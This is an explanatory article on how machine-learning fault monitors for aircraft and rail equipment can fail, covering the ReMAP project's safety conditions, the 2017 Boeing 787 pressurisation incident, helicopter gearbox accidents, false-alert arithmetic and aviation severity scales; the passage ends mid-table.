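# Safety barriers and hazard severity in machine-learning fault detection

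## How machine learning watches equipment for faults

A fault monitor reads sensor data from a machine and raises an alert when the machine is degrading or has failed. Engineers used to write the rules for these monitors by hand, such as a limit on vibration. With machine learning, they instead get the rule from a statistical model fitted to recorded sensor data. Both kinds of monitor support condition-based maintenance, in which mechanics work on a part when its measured condition calls for it. Under the older time-based maintenance, they inspect or replace the part at fixed intervals, regardless of its condition.

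Aviation has the longest documented history of equipment monitoring. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (2025), dates one of the first applications to 1973, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required airlines to monitor rotor unbalance in jet engines. (IVHM, integrated vehicle health management, is an industry term for this kind of monitoring.) Today the attraction is mostly lower costs. Rajamani cites industry figures that put airlines' spending on maintenance, repair and overhaul at $94 billion in 2023, about 11% of their expenses. He adds that most monitoring functions now in service have no effect on safety, so airlines could introduce them with little regard to regulation. Safety becomes a pressing question when an operator wants a monitor to replace an inspection.

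### The path of one alert

*Hazards and Safety Barriers related with CBM technologies* (Bieber, Lee and Mitici, 2020) describes monitoring in condition-based maintenance (CBM) as a chain of six functions: collect, relay, analyse, generate, plan and execute. The paper takes the first four from an aviation industry document and adds the last two because an alert has no effect on the aircraft until someone does the maintenance.

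Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aura*, used three years of China Southern Airlines data to model a valve in an airliner's bleed-air system, which takes compressed air from the engines. Their set-up shows how the first functions work when the valve begins to stick. Sensors *collect* readings of the pressure that the valve regulates, the engine speed and the air pressure at an intermediate stage of the engine. Lin and colleagues kept only the readings from take-off, when the system works hardest and an unusual pressure is more likely to come from a worn valve than from ordinary variation. The aircraft *relays* the data to the ground, where software *analyses* whether the pressure fits the state of the engine or suggests a valve fault, and raises an alert if it suggests a fault.

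After the warning, people do most of the work. In the workflow that Bieber and colleagues modelled on the practice of the Dutch airline KLM, a technical specialist in the maintenance control centre turns the warning into a maintenance task (*generate*). A planner decides whether mechanics can do the job between flights or need a hangar slot (*plan*), and a mechanic then replaces the valve (*execute*). Any of these steps can fail, and even a perfect model does not help if the task is scheduled for the wrong week.

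Machine learning adds three functions that come before any alert. Engineers *select* records from the collected data, *train* the model on them, and *deploy* it. In Bieber and colleagues' scheme, deploying means validating the trained model and preparing it for the analyse step. A bad choice of records can therefore affect every aircraft the model monitors.

### Telling healthy from degraded

A model can separate healthy from degraded behaviour in several ways, and the choice depends largely on what data the engineers have. If they have labelled records of past faults, they can train a classifier, which assigns each new reading to "normal" or to one of the known faults. A classifier handles poorly any fault that nobody has recorded yet.

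Engineers who have mostly healthy records can train an anomaly detector on those alone. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) applies this method to helicopter engines. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a reading and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score. The detector flags unusual readings but does not identify the fault. As components wear or technicians recalibrate sensors, normal readings drift, and a detector with a fixed threshold may produce more false alarms or start to miss faults.

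A more ambitious model estimates remaining useful life, the time left before the part fails. *Condition Based Maintenance (CBM) in the Digital Transformation Stream*, by Gros, Rolland and colleagues at Airbus, says this estimate should be a probability distribution rather than a single date. The model needs a health indicator that moves steadily in one direction as the part wears. Getting one often takes extra sensors and test-bench runs that continue until the part fails. When engineers cannot get a reliable estimate, the paper recommends the simpler task of detecting early signs of degradation.

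Fault-detection methods usually output a number, the anomaly score *s*, and someone has to choose the threshold *t* so that an alert is triggered whenever *s* ≥ *t*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *t* when the part is healthy, and the miss rate is the probability that *s* < *t* when it is degraded. Raising *t* lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Lowering both requires a score that separates healthy parts from degraded ones more cleanly.

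Because faults are rare, it is harder to catch them without raising many false alerts. According to the helicopter study, faults often make up less than 5%, or even less than 1%, of recorded data. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 records come from a degraded part, and a detector flags 95% of the degraded records and 2% of the healthy ones. It would raise 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two in three alerts would be false. A higher threshold might cut the false alerts to 20 but catch only 70 of the degraded records. A detector that never raised an alert would be right on 99% of the same records, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a detector works.

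Real alerting rules are often more complex than a single cut-off. Gros and colleagues list triggers such as several exceedances within a rolling window, a steep slope, or a remaining life below a limit at a given confidence level. Such rules help filter out one-off spikes, but the trade-off remains because a rule that waits for a second or third exceedance also alerts later.

### Why real faults are scarce in the data

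Good equipment seldom fails, and preventive maintenance makes failures rarer still. According to Gros and colleagues, the share of scheduled inspections that find a defect is normally close to zero, and fixed-interval replacement removes parts before they can break. This leaves few examples of failure for training a classifier. A usable record also needs a label, so someone has to match the sensor data with what mechanics found when they opened the part.

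Public data are scarce as a result. *Pneuma* (2026), billed as the first large public dataset of its kind from mainline commercial aircraft, covers nine fault scenarios on four aircraft types in about 921 million time steps. Rail has the same problem. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, links the rarity of safety-critical faults to severe class imbalance (far more healthy than faulty examples in the training data) and to less reliable detection. It also finds that railways have made only limited use of these methods so far.

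### What recent rail studies measured

Two rail studies from 2025 report very high scores on very few faults. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) uses air-compressor data recorded on metro trains in Porto from January to June 2022. The data contain three reported faults, two air leaks and one oil leak. The researchers kept only the days around each fault and also labelled the two hours before each failure as failure, to test whether the model could give advance warning. Their best classifier, an ensemble of decision trees that updates itself as data arrive, reached 99.62% accuracy. Its F-measure, a score that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, was 98.90% averaged over the classes.

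Of the roughly 234,000 samples labelled as failures, at most 21,600 can come from the three two-hour warning windows, so more than nine in ten come from faults already under way. A single oil leak lasting almost three days supplies 87% of them. During the test, the model also trains on each sample after predicting it, so by the second day of the leak it has already trained on many hours of the same leak. The result is therefore good evidence that the classifier recognises a fault in progress, but much weaker evidence that it would predict the next one.

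Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues (2025), in *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance*, studied track circuits, which send an electrical signal through the rails to detect whether a train occupies a stretch of track. The researchers, who work for the rail manufacturer Alstom, trained a deep neural network on ten fault cases, almost all produced in a laboratory. It classified about 99.3% of signal samples correctly. In the example they plot, it identified the coming failure 0.83% of the way from the first anomaly to the critical failure, compared with 58.95% for the conventional method. This would be a large gain in warning time if it carries over to the field. But the thousands of test samples come from the same small set of recorded fault profiles, and ten recordings provide little evidence of how faults vary between installations.

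Not every result is near-perfect. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostic Framework for Passive Ultrasonic Detection of Railway Wheel Defects* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.66, meaning that, on average, the classifier correctly identified about two thirds of the examples in a class.

In the Porto study, García-Méndez and colleagues name increased safety as a benefit but did not assess it. Their experiments recorded accuracy, F-measure and running time, and their planned follow-up concerns productivity. Mukherjee and colleagues, motivated mainly by lost time and revenue, measured accuracy, earliness and statistical confidence. A failed track circuit of this type defaults to "occupied" and stops traffic, so a missed warning there usually causes delay. The same miss rate could be far more serious on a part whose failure nobody notices.

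### The P-F interval and hidden failures

The consequences of a missed or late alert depend first on time. The P-F interval is the time from when degradation becomes detectable (P) to when the component fails (F).

```
 healthy           degrading                failed
----------------|--------------------------|---------> time
                P                          F
        degradation becomes            component
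            detectable                   fails
                |<---- P-F interval ------>|
```

An alert near P, the point where a fault first becomes detectable, leaves time to order a part and book a hangar. An alert just before F, the point of functional failure, may be correct but still come too late for the repair. An alert before P is false because there is no detectable fault yet. Bieber and colleagues use this timeline to define four safety conditions, in which monitoring is spurious, late, lost or erroneous.

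It also matters whether anybody would notice the failure without the monitor. A failure is evident if the operating crew would detect it during normal duties, and hidden otherwise. Bieber and colleagues take an example from industry guidance, in which an aircraft has four inertial units to help track its motion and needs three. The guidance classes the failure of one unit as hidden and, by itself, no threat to safety, but the loss of three or more would be hazardous or catastrophic. The crew can still report an evident failure that the monitor misses, but if the monitor misses a hidden one, the aircraft may keep flying with the fault indefinitely.

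### Maintenance credit

Maintenance credit is permission to let monitoring replace, extend or alter an established maintenance task. Rajamani gives the example of engine bearings, which shed metal into the oil as they wear. Mechanics traditionally check magnetic plugs for this debris, say every 100 flight hours. If the manufacturer adds a sensor that counts debris continuously, it may be able to justify a check every 500 hours, a credit of 400 hours. This arrangement is a hybrid because mechanics still check the plugs. The sensor would be a full alternative if it replaced the plug check altogether.

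Less frequent checks can miss a fault entirely. Suppose debris from a bearing becomes detectable at hour 1,050 and the bearing fails at hour 1,350. Mechanics who check every 100 hours have three chances to find the debris, at hours 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300. If they check every 500 hours, they have none, because the checks fall at hours 1,000 and 1,500. With the credit in place, detecting the fault between checks depends on the sensor and on whoever reads its alerts. Under the FAA's 2022 guidance, as Rajamani reports it, a monitor is safety-critical if the system it protects is safety-critical, and it needs mitigation against its own failure.

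In 2020, Gros and colleagues described a clear reluctance among airworthiness authorities to grant such credit and blamed the lack of an explicit process for assessing the risk. Since then, the FAA has published its guidance, and the airlines' standard method for planning maintenance has gained a step for checking whether a monitoring task may replace a classic one. Rajamani, who helped write another industry standard in 2025, thinks it is now harder to argue that regulators oppose these systems, though he concedes that the standard is a roadmap without detailed prescriptions.

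### Hazard, severity, likelihood and risk

Safety engineers define a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm. In machine-learning fault detection, the hazard is typically a problem with the monitoring, such as a missed alert. The equipment failure that the monitor should have caught is called the monitored failure. Severity is how bad the hazard's effect is, rated on a fixed scale that in aviation runs from no safety effect to catastrophic. Likelihood is how often engineers expect the hazard or its effect to occur, for instance per flight hour. Risk combines severity and likelihood, so a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can both require action.

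A safety barrier is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its effect less severe. Bieber and colleagues sort barriers into human, assurance and technical ones.

### The ReMAP project

Their document came out of ReMAP (Real-time Condition-based Maintenance for Adaptive Aircraft Maintenance Planning), an EU-funded research project that ran from June 2018 to August 2022. Its partners included Delft University of Technology, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, KLM and the aircraft maker Embraer's Portuguese arm, according to ReMAP's *Project Brochure* (2019). ReMAP planned field tests on Boeing 787s flown by KLM and Embraer 175s flown by KLM's regional subsidiary. According to the project's final report, *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, the partners trained and tested algorithms on ten aircraft systems and ran a six-month demonstration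 of eight monitoring solutions on one platform. To assess safety, they built a simulation of the maintenance process that estimates the probability of undesired events, and applied it to brake wear.

Deliverable 7.1, by Bieber and colleagues, came earlier, in July 2020. It aimed to identify the hazards that condition-based maintenance could introduce, propose a way to grade their severity, and list barriers against them. Bieber and colleagues drew on KLM's maintenance specialists, accident and incident investigations, and regulatory guidance. They call their table linking severity to assurance work preliminary, and they cover only alerts that demand immediate action, leaving predictions of future failures to later work.

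## The ways a fault monitor can fail

An alert has no effect until someone does the repair, so Bieber and colleagues define monitoring failure for the whole chain of functions. Under this definition, a planner's mistake counts as much as a model's error.

### The four safety conditions

In the correct case, an alert comes at the start of the P-F interval and the right repair follows. Bieber and colleagues describe four departures from this case and distinguish them by when the alert comes, whether the alert and the action are right, and whether the crew would notice the monitored failure.

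| Safety condition | Timing against the P-F interval | Alert | Maintenance action | Monitored failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Before it | False | Unnecessary | Hidden or evident |
| Late | At its end | Correct | Correct, but too late to prevent the failure | Hidden or evident |
| Lost | Never, or only after it | Missing, or correct but after the failure | None before the failure | Hidden |
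| Erroneous | Any time | Correct | Wrong | Hidden or evident |

A hypothetical backup pump, whose failure the crew would not notice, has detectable wear from flight hour 1,050 and fails at hour 1,350. An alert at hour 900 is spurious because the pump is still healthy. If the airline needs 40 flight hours to get a new pump and book a hangar, an alert at hour 1,300 is in time but one at hour 1,340 is late. Whether an alert is late therefore depends on how long the airline needs to arrange the replacement, as well as on the model.

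Monitoring is lost if no alert comes, or if a correct alert comes at hour 1,400. The effect differs from that of a late alert. After a late alert, the airline knows about the fault and flies with it for a limited time at most, but without an alert, there is no limit on how long it may fly with a hidden failure. If the failure is evident, Bieber and colleagues treat a missing alert much like a late one.

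Monitoring is "erroneous" if the alert at hour 1,100 is right but the mechanic replaces a healthy valve and leaves the worn pump in place. In the worst case, the wrong repair itself causes the failure. The name is a little misleading because it does not refer to errors by the model. If the model overlooks the worn pump, the result is lost monitoring.

### How ReMAP found its hazards

Delft University of Technology and KLM held a brainstorming session on 28 February 2019 to find out what might cause the four conditions. The ten specialists who took part came from KLM, its regional subsidiary and its maintenance company, and included engineers, a hangar planner, flight crew and a safety manager. They discussed what could go wrong, first in today's time-based maintenance and then in a future process based on condition monitoring.

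The session produced a raw list of 150 hazards, insights and obstacles. From it, the researchers drew 39 operational hazards, or ways that people or equipment could go wrong in daily work, and set aside 21 obstacles to developing and approving the technology. Their tables add up to 41 operational hazards, probably because they split two numbered hazards into "a" and "b" versions.

Of the 41 hazards, 12 involve the team that turns alerts into maintenance tasks and 10 involve the mechanics. Another seven involve the planned data team, which would run the algorithms, and three involve the monitoring system on the aircraft. Some of the hazards concern attitudes to the technology. For example, mechanics might inspect a part less carefully because they trust the monitor too much, or the task team might ignore a good alert because it trusts the monitor too little.

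These counts are weak evidence of how often each problem occurs. The specialists worked from their knowledge of the existing process, and Bieber and colleagues concede that they found it harder to imagine hazards from technology that did not yet exist. A list made this way will tend to overrepresent human mistakes relative to algorithmic ones.

To fill the gap, the researchers collected around 50 documents and found less about hazards in them than they had hoped. They ended up reading four guidance documents closely, two on helicopters and two on aircraft monitoring in general, and inferred 40 technical hazards from what the guidance asks developers and operators to prove:

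- **Integrity (19 hazards).** Someone has built the system incorrectly, or data do not pass through it intact and on time. For example, a sensor reading is wrong, or somebody illicitly alters the data.
- **Performance (14 hazards).** The system works as built but detects faults poorly. It may raise too many false alarms, miss too many faults or leave too little time before failure.
- **Contingency (7 hazards).** The system is out of action and the staff are unprepared. They may have no back-up procedure, or may not notice that the data have stopped.

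The last of these accounts for a small share of failures but deserves more attention because staff can miss it. A monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, and neither does a working monitor watching a healthy part, so staff cannot tell the two apart unless something else reveals the outage.

Bieber and colleagues also labelled each technical hazard by the way the function fails. They put 27 of the 40 under "inadequate", eight under "missed" and five under "late". When several labels fitted, they chose "inadequate" because they considered it the most severe, which partly explains its large share. The list also predates an update to one of the four documents, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on helicopter vibration monitoring. EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024) records the update.

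### Hazards that come from machine learning

None of the 40 technical hazards is specific to learned models. To add hazards that are, Bieber and colleagues used EASA's first roadmap on artificial intelligence, which lists challenges for using machine learning in aviation. They treated eight of these challenges as hazards and assigned them to the *select*, *train* and *deploy* functions.

Four problems concern integrity. Aviation's usual process for checking software has no steps for choosing training data or training a model. It also expects a written description of what the software should do, whereas a learned model gets its intended behaviour from training data, and nobody can review a huge dataset line by line. The models are also too complex to assess exhaustively. Finally, developers may want to keep training a model after it enters service, but the process assumes that software doesn't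 change once reviewers have approved it.

The other four concern performance. A model may respond unpredictably to a new input, in a way that is hard to explain to the user. A small change in the data may greatly change its behaviour. Engineers have not agreed on how to measure operational performance. If they choose the training data or settings badly, the model may do well in development but poorly on real aircraft.

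Some of these are hazards only in a loose sense. Poor training data can directly produce a missed alert, whereas the lack of an agreed performance measure only makes it more likely that an airline will accept a weak monitor without realising it. Calling this lack a gap in the checks would be clearer.

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the model's output instead. They ask two questions about it. Is the model behaving as its developers saw it behave in validation? And is the output accurate, meaning close enough to the true or best possible value? The answers give four modes by which a learned component can contribute to a hazard:

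- **Expected and accurate.** A lane-keeping system in a car correctly measures the distance to a lane marking, but the marking is an old one that roadworkers have removed. Its training data contained no such markings, so the car may drift into the next lane.
- **Expected with error.** The system overestimates the distance to a valid marking because nobody allowed for sensor errors during development, and the car leaves its lane.
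- **Unexpected and accurate.** A drone has learned that banking left is often the best way to avoid a collision. It does so when another aircraft appears head-on, where the rules of the air require both to bank right.
- **Unexpected with error.** The model's output is wrong in a way that did not show up in validation.

An ordinary failure analysis is likely to miss the "accurate" modes, because no component has failed in them. Smith and colleagues identify these modes by distinguishing the amount of error the requirements allow from the amount the wider system can safely tolerate, since an output can be within the first limit and still exceed the second.

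The scheme applies fairly well to fault monitors. If developers know that their model misses 10% of worn parts, each miss is an expected error that results in late or lost monitoring. If they train a model to alert at a wear limit that leaves too little time for a repair, its alerts will be expected and accurate but late. The unexpected and accurate mode is harder to apply, because a correct and timely alert is rarely dangerous in itself.

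The scheme by Smith and colleagues leaves out the maintenance staff. It classifies the model's outputs, so its failure modes do not include a good alert that somebody ignores. The four safety conditions cover that case but do not explain how a model came to be wrong, so an analyst needs both the scheme and the conditions.

### How a failure travels through the chain

A mistake in one step becomes a hazard only if its effect reaches the aircraft. Bieber and colleagues trace this effect along the chain of functions, and they call the method failure propagation. Their example for a learned model begins long before any alert:

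1. **Select.** Engineers choose training records that come only from flights over Europe.
2. **Train.** The model learns what a worn part looks like at European temperatures and humidity.
3. **Deploy.** Engineers validate the model. If they use records from the same flights, it passes.
4. **Analyse.** An airline uses the model on aircraft in a different climate. If the part's degradation depends on temperature or humidity, the score may cross the alert threshold late or not at all.
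5. **Generate, plan and execute.** The task team has nothing to act on until it is too late, so the planner has no time to fit the repair in before the part fails.

The outcome is late or lost monitoring, although every person after the first step may have done their job well.

Statisticians call this mismatch dataset shift, and Smith and colleagues suggest it as one likely cause of the unexpected modes. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, lists the three forms that matter here. In covariate shift, the inputs differ from those in training, as when the air is more humid. In prior shift, the mix of outputs differs, for instance because parts wear out more often in the new region. In concept shift, the joint pattern of inputs and outputs changes, so a pressure reading that indicated a healthy part in Europe might indicate a worn one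 elsewhere. Engineers can detect more humid air from the sensor data alone, but to discover that a reading now indicates a different condition, they generally need to inspect some of the parts.

In the simplest version of the method, a failure keeps the same form at every step, so a late analysis leads to a late task, a late plan and a late repair. This is a reasonable starting point, but people can change the outcome. A planner may make up for a late alert by taking the aircraft out of service at once, or waste an early one by setting a distant deadline.

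The path also depends on what the operator uses the monitor for. Suppose an airline wants only to spare mechanics a walk to the aircraft to check tyre pressure. The system sends the pressure to a screen, and a mechanic compares it with the usual limit. This use does not depend on the *analyse* function, so failures there have no effect and the assessment can leave out their hazards. It can also leave out the hazards of selecting data and training a model, since they act only through the analysis. A faulty sensor or a broken data link can still mislead the mechanic. The same equipment can therefore have fewer hazards to assess in one use than in another, and Bieber and colleagues make the intended use part of the first step of every assessment. After tracing the path, the analyst matches the outcome to one of the four safety conditions and then grades its severity.

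### The Boeing 787 incident of April 2017

On 29 April 2017, a Boeing 787-9 (registration G-ZBKF) lost cabin pressure on its way from London to New Delhi with 137 people on board. Its monitoring system had been reporting a problem for ten days. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the event to the replacement of a fan (*Boeing 787-9 Dreamliner, G-ZBKF*, 2018).

The 787 has a left and a right air-conditioning system, which also pressurise the cabin. On 18 April, mechanics replaced a recirculation fan in the right one. They had to reach through a tangle of ducts to fit it and could barely see the joint between the fan and its duct. A bad connection there is also hard to feel by hand. They connected the fan incorrectly, and air began to leak.

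The aircraft returned to service the next day. Its health-monitoring system sent the airline's ground system an alert for high leakage or low inflow in the cabin pressurisation system. This alert does not appear in the cockpit. The airline's engineers assessed it, and on 20 April they requested a leak check with a deadline of 5 May. The aircraft then made 15 more flights before the incident, and although the alert appeared on every one, nobody changed the deadline.

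The engineers waited because the aircraft was flying normally with the leak, nothing else looked wrong, and planned maintenance was due soon. They also doubted the alert. The airline told investigators that the monitoring system provides just over 1,200 maintenance alerts, that some go off by mistake, and that staff had seen this one come and go on other aircraft.

On the morning of the flight to Delhi, engineers found that a compressor in the left air-conditioning system had broken and that a piece of it had damaged the second compressor on that side. They disabled the whole left system. The airline's approved rules allowed the aircraft to fly like this, with limits on its route. The paperwork given to the engineer who disabled the system listed the outstanding leak check on the right system, but the airline did not require engineers to read that part.

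The aircraft took off at 10:07 UTC with a leaking right system as its only source of cabin pressure. At 10:29, as it climbed through 32,000 feet, the right fan stopped. About two minutes after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the crew got a warning that the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin) was rising. They began to descend, but the cabin altitude kept rising. When it passed 10,000 feet, they released the oxygen masks, declared an emergency and descended rapidly to 10,000 feet near Brussels.

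A software fault made the recorded emergency announcement too quiet to hear, so many passengers did not put their masks on, and some slept through it. The cabin altitude peaked at 10,429 feet. The aircraft returned to Heathrow without injuries, though the AAIB noted that the effects would have been more serious if the cabin altitude had kept rising.

This monitor's alert followed a fixed rule and went off if the valves that let air out of the cabin were less than 5° open in flight. The monitor is not reported to have used machine learning, but the incident is still relevant to machine-learning monitors because the failure came after the alert, in steps that do not depend on how the software reached its result.

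Bieber and colleagues match the events to hazards from the KLM session. They class the alert as unclear, since it pointed to a leak without identifying the faulty part. They judge the deadline inadequate, and the staff stopped examining new alerts once they had created a task for the first. Both judgements fit the AAIB's findings. Bieber and colleagues also list the disabling of the left system as a task that mechanics carried out inadequately, which seems unfair. The engineer followed approved procedures, but those procedures were weak because they let an aircraft depart on one system without a check on the health of the other.

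The case does not fit neatly into the four safety conditions either. "Late" comes closest, because the check would have taken place six days after the incident. But the alert was early and correct, and only the action was late. The table has no row for that combination. Earlier spurious alerts on other aircraft contributed to the delay, so one condition can make another more likely.

After the incident, Boeing changed the alert's logic to filter out invalid cases. It also changed the fault-finding manual so that engineers who get this alert check for recent work on the pressurisation system, including the fans. The airline revised its process for handling the alert.

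### Why most alerts can be false

Staff who doubt an alert are often right to do so, even when the monitor is good. Suppose a part is degraded on one flight in 1,000. The monitor detects degradation 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy flights. Over 100,000 flights, this gives:

| | Flights | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Part degraded | 100 | 90 |
| Part healthy | 99,900 | 1,998 |
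| Total | 100,000 | 2,088 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 alerts are genuine, or about 4%. In general, if *p* is the share of flights with a degraded part, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine alerts is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

With the numbers above, the genuine share of alerts is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4.3%. This is far lower than in the earlier example of 10,000 records, mainly because degradation is ten times rarer here. Even a detection rate of 100% would raise the share only to 4.8%. To make half the alerts genuine, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%.

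Repeated alerts are stronger evidence of a fault than a single alert. If the part's condition stays the same from one flight to the next and false alarms occur independently on each flight, two alerts in a row would be genuine about 67% of the time, and three in a row about 99%. On these assumptions, the 787's alerts had become very strong evidence within a few flights of the fan replacement.

Treating the alerts as independent is a strong assumption, however. A badly adjusted sensor would trigger the same false alarm on every flight, so the tenth alert would give almost no more evidence of a faulty part than the second. But a persistent alert does mean that either the part or the monitor has a persistent fault, and both call for a check. The AAIB gives no false-alarm rate for the 787 alert, so we cannot repeat the calculation with real figures. It does report that the alert had been intermittent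 on other aircraft but came up on every flight of G-ZBKF. The airline's staff did not act on that difference.

### Missed and late warnings in helicopters

Helicopters have long relied on vibration monitoring, but some have still had serious accidents. On 1 April 2009, the main rotor gearbox of a Super Puma broke up over the North Sea, and the rotor separated. The crash killed both pilots and all 14 passengers (Werfelman, 2012). A fatigue crack had split one of the small gears inside the gearbox.

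The helicopter's health and usage monitoring system recorded vibration and counted metal particles caught by a magnetic detector in the gearbox oil. The vibration data contained no unusual trend for this part of the gearbox. According to the AAIB's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011), the system had only a limited ability to detect damage in the bearings of these gears. Vibration monitoring therefore provided no barrier against this fault, and lowering the alert threshold would probably not have helped because there was no visible trend to detect.

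On 24 March, a week before the crash, the system recorded 667 warnings from the particle detector. Nobody investigated them because the computer on the ground raised no alert. The AAIB found that if someone had not closed down the helicopter's data card correctly, this computer's summary screens would show no alerts and look the same to staff as they would for a healthy gearbox.

The next day, mechanics found a metal particle on the detector. The operator asked the manufacturer for help, but a misunderstanding by email and in conversation led the manufacturer to believe the particle had come from a different detector. It was a piece of the failing gear, but whoever examined it took it for silver or cadmium plating. As a result, nobody opened that part of the gearbox, and it failed 36 flying hours later. In ReMAP's terms, a lost warning was followed the next day by an erroneous response.

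Bieber and colleagues summarise two more helicopter accidents, both from 2016. After an Airbus Helicopters EC225 accident in Norway, investigators again concluded that vibration monitoring needed to get better at detecting faults. After a Sikorsky S-92A accident, investigators concluded that the problem was getting the monitoring results in time, rather than detection. The crew would have had opportunities to abort the flight safely if they had had the data in near real time. The investigators recommended showing crews the results at least before take-off and after landing.

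Operators' routines could also delay alerts. In the North Sea fleet, staff usually transferred the data to the ground once a day, according to the AAIB's *Initial Report 1 Eurocopter AS332L2 Super Puma G-REDL* (2009). An alert could therefore be a day old before anyone saw it, however quickly the software worked. This delay hardly matters for a fault that develops over months, but if a fault becomes detectable in the morning and destroys a gearbox that afternoon, a daily transfer can deliver a correct alert too late to prevent the failure.

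GPMS International, which makes helicopter monitoring systems, argued in its comments to EASA that real-time reporting is unnecessary because modern systems can detect mechanical problems more than 50 hours ahead. It added that cockpit alerts would raise costs and discourage operators from installing monitors. The company has a commercial interest in lighter requirements, but its point about cost is fair, since fewer installed monitors would mean fewer detected faults. The claim about warning time holds only for faults that can be detected that early. In the 2009 accident, the vibration data gave no warning. The last particle warnings began about three minutes before the gearbox lost its oil pressure, and that type of helicopter could not show them to the crew.

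## How severe a monitoring failure is

After tracing a hazard to spurious, late, lost or erroneous monitoring, the analyst must decide how severe the outcome is. Missed alerts about a reading light and a hydraulic pump are both lost monitoring, but only the pump alert matters for safety. Bieber and colleagues therefore derive the severity of a monitoring failure from the severity of the failure being monitored.

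### The aviation severity scale

Aircraft designers sort failures into five levels by their effect on the people on board, the crew's workload and the safety margin. The safety margin is the protection left after the failure, such as a working backup. Bieber and colleagues take the levels from ARP4754A (misprinted in their document as "ARP-4654A"), an industry guideline on aircraft development. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recognises the guideline, uses the same five levels and gives the highest average likelihood the agency allows for each.

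| Level | People on board | Flight crew | Safety margin | Highest likelihood per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No extra work | No reduction | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | Slight reduction | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | Significant reduction | About 10⁻⁵ |
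| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too distressed or busy to do their tasks reliably | Large reduction | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | Death or incapacitation | Usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

A failure reaches a severity level if it has any one of that level's effects. For example, a failure that hurts nobody is still major if it significantly reduces the safety margin. Designers also have to judge the effect in context, including the phase of flight and whether another system can take over.

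Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours before they retire. A minor failure at the highest rate allowed would happen about 50 times to each aircraft. A major failure at its limit would happen about 500 times across the fleet, or once for every two aircraft. A hazardous failure at its limit would happen about five times across the fleet, and a catastrophic one would have a 5% chance of ever happening.

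The strictest limit comes from dividing a target accident rate among possible failures. Europe's former airworthiness code for large aeroplanes, JAR-25, put the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. The target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The limit is a convention, since the figure of 100 is an assumption.

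Besides using these numbers, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also considers it infeasible at present to assign probabilities to maintenance errors. This matters for fault monitors because many of the hazards the KLM specialists listed are human mistakes. An analyst can grade the severity of such a mistake but cannot show by calculation that it is rare enough.

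Other industries grade consequences mainly by casualties. The guidance in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives an example scale with four classes, from a minor injury to very many deaths, though the standard does not impose a single scale. The railway standard EN 50126 also gives four levels (insignificant, marginal, critical and catastrophic), with a single death as critical and several as catastrophic. Environmental and system damage can also count. Neither example includes crew workload or lost safety margin, so a false alert that only made staff trust the monitor less would be hard to classify on either, though it could be classified on the aviation scale.

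### Why ReMAP did not use the maintenance categories

Airlines already classify failures when they plan maintenance. Under their standard method, MSG-3 (named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group), planners assign each failure to one of five failure effect categories, based on whether it is evident or hidden and what it would affect.

| Category | Does the crew notice? | What the failure affects |
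|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Safety |
| 6 | Yes | Operations |
| 7 | Yes | Cost only |
| 8 | No | Safety, in combination with one other failure |
| 9 | No | Operations or cost |

A failure belongs in category 5 only if that failure alone endangers the aircraft or the people in it. The categories are still current, since a later draft of the FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* lists the 2022 revision of MSG-3 and refers to categories 5 and 8.

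Bieber and colleagues rejected these categories as too coarse for ReMAP, even though maintenance credit usually means changing a task that planners derived with MSG-3. Only two of the five categories concern safety, and category 8 covers only hidden failures, so an evident failure with a minor or major effect is classed as a matter of operations or cost. Category 8 also covers combinations of no more than two failures. The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011) warns that MSG-3 planners may not consider combinations of three or more, and may therefore set no task for a hidden failure that the safety analysis depends on. For flight controls, which have many backups, safety analysts may have to consider four or five failures together.

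The industry guidance puts the failure of one of four inertial units in category 9, but Bieber and colleagues think its severity is probably at least minor. They say much the same of a brake wear sensor, a hydraulic fluid level indicator and the filter of an air pressure regulator, which the guidance also puts in category 9 although they belong to safety-critical systems. An analyst using the MSG-3 categories would conclude that missing any of these failures had no safety effect and needed no barrier.

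### How ReMAP grades the four safety conditions

Bieber and colleagues suggest the following grades. The column headings give the severity of the failure being monitored, and the cells give the severity of the monitoring failure.

| Safety condition | No safety effect | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
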